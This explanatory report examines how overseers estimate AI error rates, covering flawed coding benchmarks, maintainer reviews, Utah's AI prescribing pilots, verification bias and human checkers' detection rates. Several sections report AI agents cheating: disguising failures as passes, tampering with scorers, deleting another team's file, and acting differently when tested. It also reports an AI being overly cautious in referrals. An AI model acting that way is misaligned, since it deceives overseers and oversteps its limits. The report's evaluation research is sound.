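OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for, as in one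 task where they covered three bugs but the description covered only one.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. But even if the other 362 tasks were flawless, the 82 faulty ones would be 16.4% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated the share at 5% to 10%, partly because the benchmark includes only issues whose fixes the software's maintainers had accepted. An accepted fix shows that a task can be solved, but the tests may reject other, equally good solutions.

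The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tasks could explain most of the remaining failures. Yet GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. On such a test, an AI that remembers the original fix can score higher than one that is better at programming.

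OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, although the closer review covered only flagged tasks and so could not find faults in the rest.

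The best models scored 80.3%, so some broken tasks are evidently passable. If all of them were impossible, no AI could score much above 70%. One reason broken tasks can be passed is that tests can be too lenient. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents chose them in 4.1%.

### Fixes that pass but aren't good enough

An audit of only the tasks that an AI fails will rarely reveal lenient tests, because lenient tests let wrong answers pass. The research organisation METR therefore looked mainly at passing changes in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the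 passing changes, for reasons ranging from poor style to not solving the problem. An overseer who cares only whether the code works would count fewer of the rejected changes as errors.

The maintainers' judgments were also noisy. When METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each acceptance rate by 68%, so an AI with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the tests' pass rates were 35 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates before this adjustment and 24 points higher after it.

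Dividing by 68% assumes that the maintainers reject 32% of good changes and never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the changes were good, rather than 50%. The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty.

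METR found that the tests had rejected an acceptable change on only 1 of 27 issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but with so few issues the true share could be as high as 18%. An overly strict test also doesn't affect the score when the AI's fix is wrong anyway, as it often was for the older models in METR's sample.

### Detection rates that depend on the AI

Like an LLM judge, a software test can catch a larger share of one AI's bad work than of another's. In METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes also had basic functional faults. Poor code quality ruled out more of GPT-5's changes than of the Anthropic models' changes.

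Cheating can make the differences much larger. Suppose two AIs each fail 40% of their tasks. One fails openly, so the tests catch every failure. The other disguises half of its failures as successes, so the tests detect only 50% of them and show an error rate of 20%. The overseer would think the cheating AI failed half as often as the other.

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists more of the tracker's results, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The intervals are wide. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with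 an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

An overseer can't convert these rates directly into detection rates, because Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than fooling a test. Faisal explains that it covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. A test that measured only free space would have passed the agent. An agent might also cross a boundary and still produce a correct result.

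*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on security tasks and found an average pass rate of 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating. If the tests never rejected an honest solution, they caught about 79% of the failures on average, and a smaller share for the models that cheated most.

To detect cheating, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an LLM to read each model's reasoning and actions. It tested this monitor on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. The monitor may miss other cases, so UK AISI treats the counts as lower bounds.

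### Experts who disagree

For some questions, the ground truth is what most experts say. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models an expert's answer to such a question as a weighted coin toss. Under this model, if three out of five doctors see a disease on an X-ray, another doctor has a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority. A doctor's expected accuracy on a set of X-rays is then the share of experts who gave the majority answer, averaged over the set.

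The model was tested on CheXpert, a set of 500 chest X-rays for which five radiologists provided the answer key and three others took the test. When only three of the five agreed on a finding, the other radiologists matched the majority 63% of the time. When all five agreed, they matched it 95% of the time. For enlarged hearts, the model predicted that the radiologists taking the test would be 80% accurate overall, and they scored 81%. An AI as accurate as these radiologists would therefore appear to err on 19% of the X-rays.

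Disagreement also hides differences between good and bad performers. The table shows accuracy at spotting support devices.

| Radiologists who agreed on the key | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The models trail the radiologists by 26 points on the clear cases but by only 5 to 7 points on the most disputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially if even experts score low. To do this, the overseer needs several opinions on each question, because one expert's answer can't show disagreement. An adjudicator who settles a dispute between two experts only adds a third opinion.

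An AI's score can exceed the rate at which experts agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models matched a disputed answer key better than people did, and argue that chance could explain this. But an AI can also outscore individual experts by predicting what most of them would say. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would see a disease on a certain kind of X-ray. An AI that always reported the disease on such X-rays would match the majority of a random panel of five 68% of the time, while a single radiologist would match it 54% of the time. With a panel of 25, the AI would match the majority 85% of the time. A larger panel therefore raises the highest score an AI can expect, though the majority can still be wrong about the patient.

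### Repairing the key

Errors in answer keys can be corrected, and AI can help find them. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes an experiment in which specialists with PhD-level training checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. They were right on 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. If their labels had been used as the answer key, a perfect AI would have appeared wrong on 39% of those claims.

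Amazon then had an AI fact checker challenge the labels it disagreed with, and it had to submit evidence and reasons each time. An auditor compared these with the reasons for the original label and changed the label if the AI had the better case. After four rounds, 90.9% of the labels on the hidden claims were correct. The experts were much more accurate as auditors, probably because comparing two arguments is easier than finding all the evidence from scratch.

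This procedure misses mistakes that the AI shares with the answer key, because it rechecks a label only if the AI disagrees with it. Suppose the key to 1,000 yes-or-no questions has 50 wrong answers, and the AI gets 100 questions wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the AI shares only 5 of the key's 50 mistakes. Auditors who settle every disagreement correctly will correct the key's other 45 mistakes and measure an error rate of 9.5%, close to the true 10%.

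Now suppose the AI has the same misconceptions as the people who wrote the key, and shares 40 of the key's 50 mistakes. It disagrees with the key on only 70 of the 1,000 questions, so its measured error rate is 7%. The auditors find that the AI was right on 10 of those 70 and correct the key, which lowers the measured rate to 6%. Every correction was right, but the estimate is now further from the true rate of 10%. If another AI correctly answers the 40 questions where the key is still wrong, all 40 answers will be marked as errors.

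As with agreement between models, a random sample of the agreed answers would reveal shared mistakes. Here 40 of the 930 agreed answers are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about four wrong answers. If the budget allows, the auditors can review every answer, as was done for FinTradeBench. In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), people check the reference answer to every generated question with help from GPT-6.1 Sol and make the final decision themselves.

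A full review still depends on reviewers not simply adopting the AI's view. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had its engineers form their own judgement from the task, the tests and the original fix before looking at the automated analysis.

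## Spot checks and later signs of error in systems in use

Once an AI is serving real customers or patients, the overseer usually has no set of correct answers to check its outputs against. The overseer can ask experts to review some outputs, or wait for complaints and other signs of error. Utah publishes how many outputs physicians must review in its pilots of AI prescribing, so it is possible to work out what an overseer could learn from those reviews.

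### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne under three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only topical treatments and must turn away severe cases. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, covering up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect.

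ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the third. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from the regulator, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, matches ABC News on both points.

In two other pilots, an AI only renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. One uses Doctronic's AI. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy gets them and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The other pilot uses Legion Health's AI to renew psychiatric medicines. The office also requires 250 reviews before issue and 1,000 afterwards for this pilot,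 followed by monthly random samples.

The table shows the highest error rate that would be plausible, by the rule of three, if the reviewers found no errors. It assumes that each patient had one prescription and that Nolla's 500 patients include the first 100.

| Pilot | Reviewed before issue | Limit if no errors | Reviewed by the end of stage two | Limit if no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health | 100 | 3% | 500 | 0.6% |
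| Doctronic | 250 | 1.2% | 1,250 | 0.24% |
| Legion Health | 250 | 1.2% | 1,250 | 0.24% |

If the reviewers catch only half of the errors, Nolla's limits double to 6% and 1.2%. Having two physicians in the first stage helps if they overlook different errors. Two physicians who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91% if their misses were independent, but fewer if, for example, both relied on the same poor photograph.

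Nolla's AI also doesn't have to be free of errors to advance. ABC News lists the conditions as 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The table shows the chance that an AI with a true error rate of 10% would reach 95% agreement, assuming the reviewers never object to a correct prescription.

| Share of errors the reviewers catch | After 100 prescriptions | After 500 prescriptions |
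|---|---|---|
| All | 6% | Almost zero |
| Half | 62% | 55% |

With perfect reviewers, this AI will almost certainly fail the larger review. If the reviewers miss half of the errors, the AI appears to err 5% of the time, exactly the limit, so it passes about half the time however many prescriptions they review.

### What agreement with physicians measures

Physicians also object to decisions that other physicians would accept. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, based on a small sample that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one of the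 two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

The second physician looked only at cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement figure. Out of every 100 renewals, the first physician questioned 9, and the second approved about 6 of those. If the two physicians are interchangeable, the second should also have questioned about 6 of the other 91 after reviewing them. Both physicians would then approve about 85 of the 100 renewals and agree on about 88, including the 3 or so that both questioned.

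This fits what Utah officials told the state's medical board. According to the slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That result is encouraging, but it makes the agreement rate an imprecise measure of the AI's errors. If physicians disagree on about 12% of cases, an overseer can't easily tell from a 91% agreement rate whether the AI makes real mistakes in 1% of cases or 5%.

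The agreement rate also depends on what the reviewers compare. Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians on 500 urgent-care consultations. Their first-choice diagnoses matched in 81% of cases, but their treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%.

An AI that makes no mistakes can still fail a very strict agreement target. Legion Health needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, which allows at most 4 disagreements. If its physicians questioned sound renewals as often as Doctronic's physicians questioned renewals in general, a flawless AI would get about 22 objections. Legion's list of medicines is narrower, so its reviewers may well agree more often. But they could also reach the target by objecting less readily, and Fox and colleagues' audit of medical notes showed how much a reviewer's standard can change the result.

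A single agreement rate can also hide differences between medicines. Doctronic's AI may renew about 190 drugs, so 250 reviews would cover each drug less than twice on average. The original rule allowed the pilot to move to its second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 for each group of medicines. If the reviewers found no errors in a group, the 1.2% limit would apply to that group instead of to an average weighted toward the most common drugs.

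The results also describe the AI as it was during those five months. When the AI referred a renewal to a physician instead of approving it, the physician considered this overly cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. About 9% of all cases could then move from physicians to the AI. The 91% agreement rate doesn't cover these cases, so physicians would need to review a new set. The state is in no hurry for this change. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

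### How much a monthly sample can detect

In the third stage, the monthly sample may contain very few prescriptions. Nolla's pilot lasts 12 months under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), and the first two stages take at least 12 weeks. If the AI then issues 200 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample will cover 20 a month, or about 180 by the end of the pilot. Finding no errors in those 180 would only put an upper limit of 1.7% on the error rate.

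Such a sample would also be slow to reveal that the AI had got worse. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, a month's sample of 20 prescriptions would have a 36% chance of containing no errors. It would take three months for the chance of sampling at least one error to reach 95%, and by then the AI would have issued about 30 wrong prescriptions. Spreading the same reviews over four weekly samples would reveal some errors a few weeks sooner but wouldn't make the estimate more precise.

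The reviews can't show how the AI would do on patients it must turn away, such as minors and people with severe acne. This limits what the state can learn, as in the abstention trap, although here the reason for caution is obvious.

### Checking only the doubtful outputs

If Nolla's physicians added the escalations and side effects to the random sample, they would overestimate the error rate, as would an overseer who checks only low-confidence answers. This is *verification bias*, which arises when the chance of checking an output depends on how suspicious it looks. Begg and Greenes analysed it in 1983 for medical tests, where doctors are more likely to order a definitive examination for patients whose first test was positive.

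Suppose an overseer checks a share *p* of the outputs, chosen in any way at all, and a fraction *m* of those are wrong. The unchecked outputs could all be right or all be wrong. From the bounds that Choi and colleagues give for accuracy, it follows that the true error rate could lie anywhere from

*pm* to *pm* + 1 − *p*

If the overseer checks 5% of the outputs and finds 10% of those wrong, the true error rate may be anywhere from 0.5% to 95.5%. The range is always 1 − *p* wide, where *p* is the share of outputs checked, so even checking half of them leaves a range of 50 percentage points.

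If the checked outputs were the ones that looked most doubtful, the error rate among the unchecked ones is probably no higher. An overseer who assumes this can narrow the range for the true rate to between 0.5% and 10%. The assumption is often reasonable, but it fails if the AI makes many mistakes that look convincing, and the overseer can't test it using the checked outputs.

A small random sample gives a much better estimate. Suppose an overseer has checked the 500 most doubtful of 10,000 outputs and found 50 errors. With the other 9,500 unchecked, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 95.5%. The overseer then checks 200 of those 9,500 at random and finds 6 errors, or 3%. The estimated overall rate is now 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 3% = 3.35%, with a 95% interval from about 1.8% to 6.6%.

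If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, the outputs checked in the test provide little information about its unchecked outputs.

The Utah pilots differ in how clearly they require random selection. Legion Health's monthly samples must be random. Doctronic's agreement calls for "a structured sampling approach" but doesn't specify how to pick the 5% to 10% of renewals. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample at random in the third phase, which it would need to do to draw precise conclusions about the other renewals.

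### How verification bias distorts a check's own error rates

Under Doctronic's agreement, an LLM judge also reviews every patient interaction. Physicians could use their own reviews to estimate how often this judge errs, but the estimate would be wrong if they looked mainly at the cases it flagged.

Suppose the judge is the good check from earlier sections, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and that 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. The judge flags 80 wrong outputs and 90 right ones. Physicians examine all 170 flagged outputs and a random 83 of the 830 others, which include 2 wrong outputs on average.

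| | Wrong outputs | Right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and examined | 80 | 90 |
| Unflagged and examined | 2 | 81 |
| All unflagged outputs, estimated | 20 | 810 |

Among the outputs that physicians examined, the judge flagged 80 of 82 errors and 90 of 171 correct outputs. An overseer who used these figures directly would estimate a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 53%. But physicians examined only a tenth of the unflagged outputs, so the overseer corrects the estimates by counting each examined unflagged output ten times. This gives the true detection rate of 80% (80 of 100 errors) and the true false-alarm rate of 10% (90 of 900 correct outputs).

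The correction works because each output's chance of being reviewed by a physician depended only on whether the judge had flagged it. If the physicians had also picked out unflagged cases that looked odd, multiplying by ten would overstate the number of missed errors. The estimate is noisy because it depends on about 2 errors found among 83 outputs. Finding 4 instead would lower the estimated detection rate to 67%.

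### Complaints and reports of harm

An overseer can also wait for patients to report problems. After about three months of the Doctronic pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That record is reassuring about the pilot as a whole, but it reflects the AI and physicians together, because physicians had to approve every renewal during that time and would have stopped at least some of the AI's mistakes before they could harm a patient.

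Reports will matter more once the AI acts by itself, but many errors will never be reported. Doctronic has to report adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", so the state won't learn of outcomes that no one mentions to the company. Suppose one wrong prescription in ten causes a problem that the patient notices, and half of those patients report it. Reports would then reveal 5% of wrong prescriptions. If 500 patients report nothing, the error rate could still be as high as about 12%, compared with 0.6% if perfect reviewers had checked all 500 prescriptions and found no errors.

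Reports also arrive late. If a fault takes two months to cause noticeable harm and the AI issues 200 prescriptions a month, about 400 patients will have received prescriptions from the faulty system before the first report. Nolla has to tell the state about any severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. This limits further harm, but the 24 hours start only when someone learns of the event.

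The number of complaints can even fall while the number of errors rises. The electricity company's customers are probably much more likely to ring back if the AI overstates their bill than if it understates it. Suppose the AI overstates 50 bills and understates 50, and that 40% of the overcharged customers and 2% of the undercharged ones complain. The company gets about 21 complaints. If an update changes the errors to 20 overstated bills and 100 understated ones, and customers complain at the same rates, the company gets about 10 complaints, although the AI makes 20 more errors.

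### Reversed changes in software

Software companies can easily count one later sign of error, since their records show when a developer reverses an earlier change. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of proposed changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The share of changes later reversed stayed about the same, as did the rate of follow-up fixes.

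Similar reversal rates could mean that the AI-written changes were about as reliable as the earlier ones, which is the simplest explanation, or that the error rate and the share of errors leading to a reversal changed in opposite directions. The reversal rate is the product of the two. For example, it is 2% if 5% of changes are faulty and developers reverse 40% of those, and also if 8% are faulty and developers reverse 25% of those.

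This share might have fallen because the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, and larger changes are often harder to undo, especially once other work depends on them. Developers reverse a change only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is the best remedy. They may instead repair the fault with a new change. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while changes of all kinds grew 1.8-fold. They couldn't determine whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature, which is some evidence against a large increase in new faults.

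The share of changes that at least one person reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. With less human review, more faults should get through and cause reversals later, so a flat reversal rate could mean that the code or the automated reviewers were good. But it could also mean that developers knew the code less well and were slower to notice its faults.

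Human attention has declined at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers software projects at 224 organisations and finds that people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for the rest. An overseer who compared the reversal rates of AI-written and other changes would therefore be comparing two groups that had received different amounts of scrutiny.

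The delay before a reversal matters more when output is growing quickly. Suppose a company's output triples steadily over a year, and each reversal comes three months after the faulty change. Dividing this month's reversals by this month's changes then gives a rate 24% too low, because the reversals are of changes made three months ago, when there were fewer. The company can avoid this by following each month's changes for the same length of time, but it then has to wait for results on the newest ones. In He and colleagues' data, which end in April 2026, the most recent period had the most changes, and those changes had had little time to cause trouble.

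To find out how many errors reversals miss, the company could ask engineers to examine 300 randomly chosen changes from the previous year. Suppose they found 30 faulty changes, of which developers had already reversed 6. The detection rate would be about 20%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 37%. That interval would be too wide to show whether the detection rate had fallen since developers started using AI, unless the fall was very large. The same sample would also give an estimate of the error rate, 10%, that doesn't rely on reversals.

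## Experiments on people who check AI: do their beliefs follow the evidence?

Physicians and engineers who examine an AI's outputs have their own detection and false-alarm rates, like any other check, and they must turn what they find into a belief about the AI's error rate. An ideal Bayesian overseer weights each check by how noisy it is. People who give every check too little weight learn more slowly than this overseer, but with enough checks they still reach the right error rate. People who overlook half of the AI's errors and raise no false alarms end up believing the error rate is half its true value, however many outputs they check.

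### Stated reliability and observed errors

Before people check anything, someone has often told them how reliable the AI is. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, models how they revise that figure. Suppose a person hears that an AI is right on a share *R* of claims, then sees *n* of its verdicts, of which *m* are right. The person's perceived reliability is

(κ*R* + *m*) / (κ + *n*)

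where κ is the number of observed verdicts that the statement is worth to that person. Bayes' rule gives the same average for a Beta prior, so a person who follows the formula is an ideal learner if κ matches how trustworthy the statement really is.

Too large a κ slows learning. For example, a vendor might claim an error rate of 2% for an AI whose true rate is 10%. If κ is 50, a person who has seen 100 verdicts, 10 of them "wrong", will estimate the error rate at 7.3%. If κ is 500, the same person will estimate 3.3% and will need 1,000 verdicts to reach 7.3%.

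Trattner supports the general idea with earlier research in which people revised a stated accuracy after observing a different one. The exact formula is an assumption, chosen for its simplicity. The paper reports no new data, and its simulations only show what the assumptions imply. The setting is also unusually favourable because people read a correct explanation after every claim, so they learn whether the AI was right even if they didn't check.

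The experiment by Anthis and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large κ can be. People watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail one, three or five times. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, which paid $0.50 per success. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. Someone who took the ten results at face value would value the chance at $0.45 after one failure and $0.25 after five, a drop of $0.20, whereas the actual bids dropped by only $0.06. In Trattner's formula, the smaller drop corresponds to a κ of about 23, so the ten results counted for less than half as much as what people already believed. The figure is rough because participants had to write the AI's instructions themselves, and their bids probably also reflected doubts about doing that well.

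People may learn even less about AI's error rate from everyday use. In the survey *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), users and non-users of generative AI were about equally likely to think that it often makes mistakes. The odds of thinking so were almost four times higher among people who didn't find it useful than among people who found it very useful. Those who found it very useful may have encountered fewer mistakes or noticed fewer, and a survey can't show which.

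### Weighing the AI's judgement against one's own

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) measured how people combine an AI's judgement with their own. In the first stage, 1,501 US adults each classified 30 statements from FEVEROUS as true or false. They saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated so that, for example, about 80% of statements rated at 80% were true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer and saw the correct answer after each statement.

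Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). But they did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better to follow it. The share of statements they called true implies that they caught about 56% of the false statements and rejected about 17% of the true ones, which gives the average participant a *J* of about 0.39, even with the AI's help.

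People under-responded to the AI mainly because they trusted their own evidence too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. An ideal reasoner with two independent pieces of evidence would give each a weight of 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6.

These weights can change whether a person judges a statement true or false. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI rates a statement 80% likely to be true, and the person's own research, taken alone, implies 30%. An ideal reasoner would combine these to get 63%. A person using the participants' weights would get 44% and call the statement false.

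The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting their neglect of the AI. Professionals may differ, since radiologists in an earlier study with the same kind of analysis gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87 and the AI's only 0.26.

An overconfident checker who never sees the correct answers will mark some of the AI's right answers as wrong and underestimate the AI's accuracy. The participants did see the correct answers, but their own accuracy barely improved over the 30 or 40 statements they judged.

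They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. That made sense in this experiment because the AI's confidence was reliable. But Choi and colleagues found that many models are overconfident, and people using such a model would check its most confident mistakes least carefully.

### Errors that checkers can't recognise

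Most overseers have to find the errors themselves. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examines an influential 2022 experiment in which people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. The original researchers thought cross-examining the model was part of the reason. But on MMLU questions, people did best when they sent the model no messages, and each extra message was associated with lower odds of a correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Hard questions could also have caused the longer conversations, so the pattern is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

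The strategy can produce good scores with hardly any oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and defers on the other 60 to an AI that is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. The person gets 40 right on their own and 45 by deferring, for a total of 85. They have caught 10 of the AI's 25 errors, all on questions where they didn't need its help.

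If the person instead has a stronger AI that gets those 40 questions right and errs on 5 of the other 60, they catch none of its errors, and the total of 95 is the AI's own score. If they estimated the AI's error rate from the questions they could judge, they would put it at zero, and more questions of the same kind would only make them more confident. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o in their fact-checking task, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

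Recchia and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 106 freelancers in the UK. Each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first saw an answer from GPT-4. These answers were right 75% of the time, but the freelancers knew only that they were right most of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. None of the freelancers were told which answers were right.

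People with the list got 73% right and people without it 74%, so neither group beat deferring to GPT-4. Their checking may still have been somewhat informative. Someone who correctly overruled 3 of GPT-4's 12 wrong answers but also overruled 3 or 4 of its 36 right ones would score about the same as someone who always deferred. Their detection rate would be 25%, their false-alarm rate about 10% and their *J* about 0.15.

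The most worrying result is that research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. A search that finds no error does justify a small rise in confidence. If a person's research would expose one wrong answer in five and never cast doubt on a right one, finding no error should raise their confidence from 75% to 79%, while finding one should lower it to zero. An ideal Bayesian's average confidence in wrong answers would therefore fall to 63%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, although by less than their confidence in right ones. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, and they seem to have treated this as much stronger evidence than it was.

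More research of this kind would make the bias worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study that found a similar problem in software. The 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of tests that could have exposed those defects.

### How many planted errors experts catch

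In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured detection directly by planting errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each aspect and said how much they agreed. The researchers had changed some of the scores by at least two points. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores.

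An expert counted as having caught an error if they rated their agreement 1 or 2 out of 5. The table shows the results for the 26 valid planted errors.

| Size of the planted error | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |
| All | 44% |

The experts also rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores, so their overall *J* was 0.34. If checkers like these checked 100 outputs from an AI with an error rate of 10%, the corrected estimate of that rate would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for a perfect check.

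The overall detection rate is misleading for an AI whose mistakes are mostly small. If 10% of its scores were wrong, all by two points, these experts would flag 11.9% of its scores. An overseer who corrected that figure with the overall detection rate of 44% would estimate an error rate of 5.6%, a little over half the true rate.

The experts probably caught more errors than they would in ordinary work, because they had already formed their own opinion of each video, about a quarter of the scores in the analysis were wrong, and the researchers had removed errors that nobody could verify from the video. When checkers lack the relevant knowledge, all of them can miss an error. One video about cell division put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation, but the AI spotted the mistake.

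The experts changed their scores in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was correct. An expert whose first score was right had no reason to change it, so these low rates don't show that the experts ignored the AI.

### When errors are rare

AI errors are often much rarer than one in four, and people are worse at finding rare things. The best evidence comes from *visual search*, experiments in which people look for a target among other objects. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes one, published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, in which non-experts looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed a significantly larger share of the tools when 2% of the images contained one than when 50% did, and they raised fewer false alarms. Untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets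 when 10% of images or fewer contain one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

Experts show the same effect. In another study, radiologists read 100 mammograms in a laboratory, half of them showing cancer. Over many months, the researchers also mixed the same 100 cases into the hospital's normal work, where only three or four women in every 1,000 screened have cancer. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers during normal work, more than twice the share they missed in the laboratory.

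Part of this follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a shadow on an image is ten times as likely if the patient has a tumour as if they don't. If half of all patients have tumours, a patient with such a shadow has a 91% chance of having one. If only 2% have tumours, the chance is 17%, and a reader who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should leave the image unmarked. But someone who counts the marks to estimate an error rate needs the detection rate to stay constant, and here it changes with the error rate.

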